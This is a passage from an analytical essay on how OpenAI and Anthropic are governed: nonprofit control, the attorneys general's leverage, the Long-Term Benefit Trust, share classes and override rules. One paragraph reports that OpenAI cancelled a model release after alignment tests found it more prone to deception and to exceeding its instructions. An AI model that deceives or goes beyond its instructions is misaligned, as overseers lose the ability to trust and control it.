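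The weak point is that the same people can sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. The states required only two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. Any others who hold both positions are supervising themselves. California's remedy is annual training on their duties, which the company's own compliance officer helps provide. The Foundation's board can also give up the Foundation's Class N shares, and with them its control of the company.

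Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. He overstates the point a little, since the board did try to in 2023. But three of the four directors who tried had left the board within a week, and the new board proposed giving up control a year later.

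### Can an attorney general do what DeepMind could not?

DeepMind had nobody outside Google who could sue Google for breaking its promises, but state attorneys general have been able to take OpenAI's charity to court since it was founded. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Usually only these officials and the charity's own directors can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

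This power changed the outcome in 2025. Not for Private Gain, the campaign against the conversion, said the original proposal would have left the nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control after talks with both attorneys general. The campaigners deserve some of the credit, but they needed officials who could act on their complaints. DeepMind's staff were also unhappy when their plan failed, but they had no official with that power to appeal to.

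The attorneys general were in an unusually strong position, however, because OpenAI wanted them not to oppose its restructuring. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring, so a long court battle would have been very expensive. Now that the deal is done, the states have to notice a breach and sue to enforce it. California gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own rights. It can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such changes, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the memorandum.

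A release decision would be much harder to challenge. OpenAI's mission is so broad that its directors could defend almost any release as a benefit to humanity, and judges are reluctant to second-guess directors who act carefully and without a conflict of interest. An attorney general would have a good case if the directors had openly put profit first or had ignored the Safety and Security Committee, but a weak one if they had only misjudged a model's risks.

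State officials also have other interests. California's memorandum praises OpenAI for creating thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars of economic impact a year, and the company agreed to keep its headquarters in the state. An official who wants a company to stay has a reason not to push it too far, though that does not mean California went easy on OpenAI.

The attorneys general supply part of what DeepMind lacked. They can make it difficult for OpenAI to dismantle its nonprofit control, and have done so once. They are less able to make the nonprofit use that control. DeepMind could not easily have copied the arrangement after 2014, because the officials' authority comes from OpenAI's origin as a charity, and Google would have had to agree to turn DeepMind into one.

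### Since the recapitalisation

Musk tried to enforce the charitable purpose in court. His lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and he asked the court to remove Altman from the board and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The jury answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026), so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal. Even if he wins, he has a conflict of interest in guarding OpenAI's mission because he owns a competing AI company.

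In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes OpenAI's decision as "seemingly unilateral" and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have been involved, but the public explanation came from the company's management.

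The decision did OpenAI some harm, since it came the day before the company's annual developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. It is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. It is much weaker evidence about whether the nonprofit's control works, because that control matters most when the managers want to release a model and the committee does not.

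OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing, but in September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

If OpenAI went public, it would have the scattered shareholders of Hart and Zingales's model, but a hostile bidder could not use their votes to install new directors while the Foundation holds its Class N shares. The pressure on nonprofit control would come from OpenAI's need for money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently cut a fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and lowered the valuation it was seeking, because investors were less interested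 than it had hoped. Future investors could ask for weaker nonprofit control in return for paying more, and the Foundation's directors would have to decide whether to refuse.

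## Does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoid these failures?

Anthropic arranged for outsiders to choose some of its directors before it depended on any large investor. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 and that year wrote an early version of the arrangement into the documents for its first major funding round. Anthropic completed the design in 2023 and called it the Long-Term Benefit Trust. DeepMind's founders had asked Google to give up control it already held, whereas Anthropic's later investors bought shares in a company that had already promised part of its control to outsiders.

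### How the trust works

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. When it published the trust's design, it noted that even in this kind of company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Directors therefore have good reason to put shareholders first. To counter this, Anthropic issued special Class T shares, which carry the right to elect and remove some of its directors, and gave them to a purpose trust. Such a trust pursues a stated aim instead of paying money to named people. This one shares Anthropic's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

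The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, but trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold no equity in Anthropic. The number of directors they could elect grew as time passed and the company raised more money, and was to reach a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also warn the trust before it takes certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

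Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust would probably have to do this through the board. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors they had elected to delay it, and replace any who refused.

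### A majority that lasted a month

The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That was within the four-year limit. But another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust did not promptly replace him.

In October the board therefore had seven seats and six directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust had chosen three of them: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Common shareholders had elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive could break a 3-3 tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

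Suppose management asked this board to approve a risky contract and the trust's three appointees voted against it. The 3-3 tie would normally block the contract, but Dario Amodei could use his casting vote to approve it. If the three appointees proposed to delay a model, he could break the tie against them. He presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest, but he would still keep his job because three votes out of six are not a majority. If the trust appointed a fourth director who agreed with the other three, they would win all these votes 4-3.

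The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows no new director between 26 October, when the company filed its prospectus, and 10 November, when it began presenting the share offering to investors. By then the seat had been empty for about six months, during which Anthropic prepared the largest change to its governance since 2023. The trustees may have struggled to find a good candidate, or a candidate may have needed time to sell conflicting investments. Even so, choosing directors is the trustees' main job, and the vacancy came at a bad time.

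### What the stock market listing gives the founders

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the co-founders would get extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic later gave the details in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its Nasdaq listing. The prospectus divides the company's stock into five classes.

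| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
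| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Class F is a single share that lets the co-founders decide ordinary shareholder votes and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Neither the founders nor the public can use their general votes to remove the trust's directors. Together, the trust and the founders choose the whole board, so outside investors cannot replace Anthropic's directors as Google could always replace DeepMind's.

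The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes but own much less of the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5 percent of Anthropic, which puts the seven founders' combined stake at roughly 10 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company and still 50.1 percent of the votes.

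Giving away shares should weaken the founders' financial reasons to cut corners, though it would not remove them. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and 2 percent of that is $30 billion. People can also cut corners because they want to win, which pledging shares does not change.

The founders must act as a group to use Class F. If most of the founders still at the company cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60 percent of Class A votes were cast for a proposal, 60 percent of Class F votes would be too, and the public shareholders' view would prevail.

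A majority takes four of the original seven founders, but only two if three remain. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among those three, they could control 50.1 percent of general votes by themselves. Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover, and the trust would be the strongest single power at Anthropic.

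Nasdaq currently treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the independent trust elects most of its board. This exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust still makes its own appointments, but its power has had the side effect of giving management more say over the board's affairs.

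### Google as a backer without a vote

Anthropic's position on formal control is nearly the opposite of DeepMind's. Google is DeepMind's sole owner, but at Anthropic it holds only Class N stock, which carries no ordinary votes. If Google sells those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. Amazon, another large backer, has also agreed to cap its stake at 12 percent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

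Google still has practical leverage because Anthropic needs money and computing power. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If the directors held back a model for safety reasons, sales might fall short of a revenue target and Google might not have to pay. The directors would face this pressure even if Google never asked for the release or knew about the dispute. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the public contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay it would take to put the money at risk.

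Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders. Broadcom, a chip company, agreed to let Anthropic pay up to $42 billion in rent on Broadcom's equipment with notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt, and the rate on new notes rises to 13 percent during what the agreement calls a breach period. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion.

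Google has less leverage over Anthropic, however, than it had over DeepMind, whose only source of money was its owner. Anthropic has customers, positive cash flow and contracts with competing cloud providers, so losing Google's support would hurt the company but might not destroy it. The trust's directors could probably delay a single model without endangering the company. They would find it much harder to slow Anthropic down for several years, because it would still have to pay for computing power.

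### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Under the 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust by agreement with the board or the other shareholders. A supermajority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats. Anthropic called these provisions a "failsafe" but did not publish the trust agreement.

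*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The complaint was fair, because the trust's power depends heavily on how many votes shareholders need to override it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, gave some of the missing details by publishing voting thresholds from a copy of the company's charter obtained from the state of Delaware. Reports before the listing put the threshold for an override at 85 percent of shareholder votes.

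In October 2026 loops read the latest charter and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic made the agreement public on 26 October, when it filed the trust's and the founders' agreements as exhibits to the prospectus. loops had also asked for a separate voting agreement, which might limit the trust's choice of directors. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes no document with that name.

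Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the prospectus and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This may mean that Anthropic replaced the 85 percent rule when it created the new classes of stock.

The difference matters because Class F gives the founders 50.1 percent of general votes. If removing the trust still took 85 percent of those votes, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A holders, who have 49.9 percent. That is about 70 percent of the Class A votes, including those of many outside investors. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would not need outside investors at all. Under an 85 percent rule, outside investors also could not remove the trust without the founders.

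The trust is well protected from the public market but less so from the people who run Anthropic. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get Sam Altman back in 2023, but Anthropic's employees would have a vote. Many of them presumably also own stock, which would make them what the Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift calls superstakeholders.

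Employees might still be the best people available to decide the trust's future. They know far more about the models than ordinary shareholders do, and some of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. Those who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock, and with it their say in the decision. A formal vote could also give the trustees time to explain themselves, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. How well a vote would protect the trust depends on the majority required and on whether employees feel free to vote against their chief executive.

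Some kind of override is also easy to defend. The trustees choose one another and lose no money if Anthropic fails, so without an override nobody could remove a group that became reckless. Fortune (2026) compares this risk with what happened after the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and let it keep an independent board. DeepMind's founders later wanted roughly the same arrangement from Google. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever could not easily remove them. Seven American states withdrew nearly $1 billion of pension money from Unilever over Ben & Jerry's politics. Fortune also reports on a law paper that rates Anthropic's model above OpenAI's.

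Fried's argument is a good reason to let someone overrule the trust, but it does not show that management should have that power. A court or a regulator could also remove trustees who neglected their duties. Giving the founders a large part in the decision makes the trust least secure in a dispute with them, when it would most need its independence.

### Would the trustees use their power?

An override only matters if the trustees do something that others want to undo. The trustees could also fail by doing too little, and outsiders would find it hard to make them act. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trust is supposed to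 check these same parties, so they have good reason to sue if it becomes too aggressive but little reason to sue if it is inactive.

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations has a similar gap. It lets shareholders, but not members of the public, sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. Once a company is listed, owning $2 million of its stock is enough to bring a case. At OpenAI, state attorneys general can at least enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

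The trustees' backgrounds also raise doubts. The first five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Of those five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained a trustee in October 2026. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

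Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports this. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research, nor did any of the three directors they had on the board in October. Two of those directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has useful experience running a company that has to prove its products safe before selling them, but a drug regulator makes the final decision in his industry.

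The trustees choose directors, so they do not need to be able to evaluate a model themselves. A former central banker probably knows more than most AI researchers about resisting pressure from powerful people, and Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. But if management assured the board that a model was safe and a few worried researchers disagreed, neither the trustees nor their directors would have much basis for siding with the researchers. A trust with one or two specialists would be better placed to judge such a dispute, and this one had an empty seat it could have offered to a specialist.

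The trust has also never publicly opposed management on an important decision. In 2026, Anthropic's executives themselves refused to drop the company's restrictions on military use, so that dispute did not test whether the trust would have made them refuse. Trustees may well have changed decisions in private, as good boards often do, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have. Anthropic's investors and staff have not yet had to accept a costly decision that its managers opposed.

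Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on this structure. Public shareholders cannot vote out the trust's directors, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price would make employees poorer and raising capital more expensive, so everyone at the company would feel the financial cost of a delay within hours of its announcement.

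The public has little evidence of how the trustees would respond. They wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress towards its mission. DeepMind Health's reviewers had far less power than the trustees, but they published their own reports.
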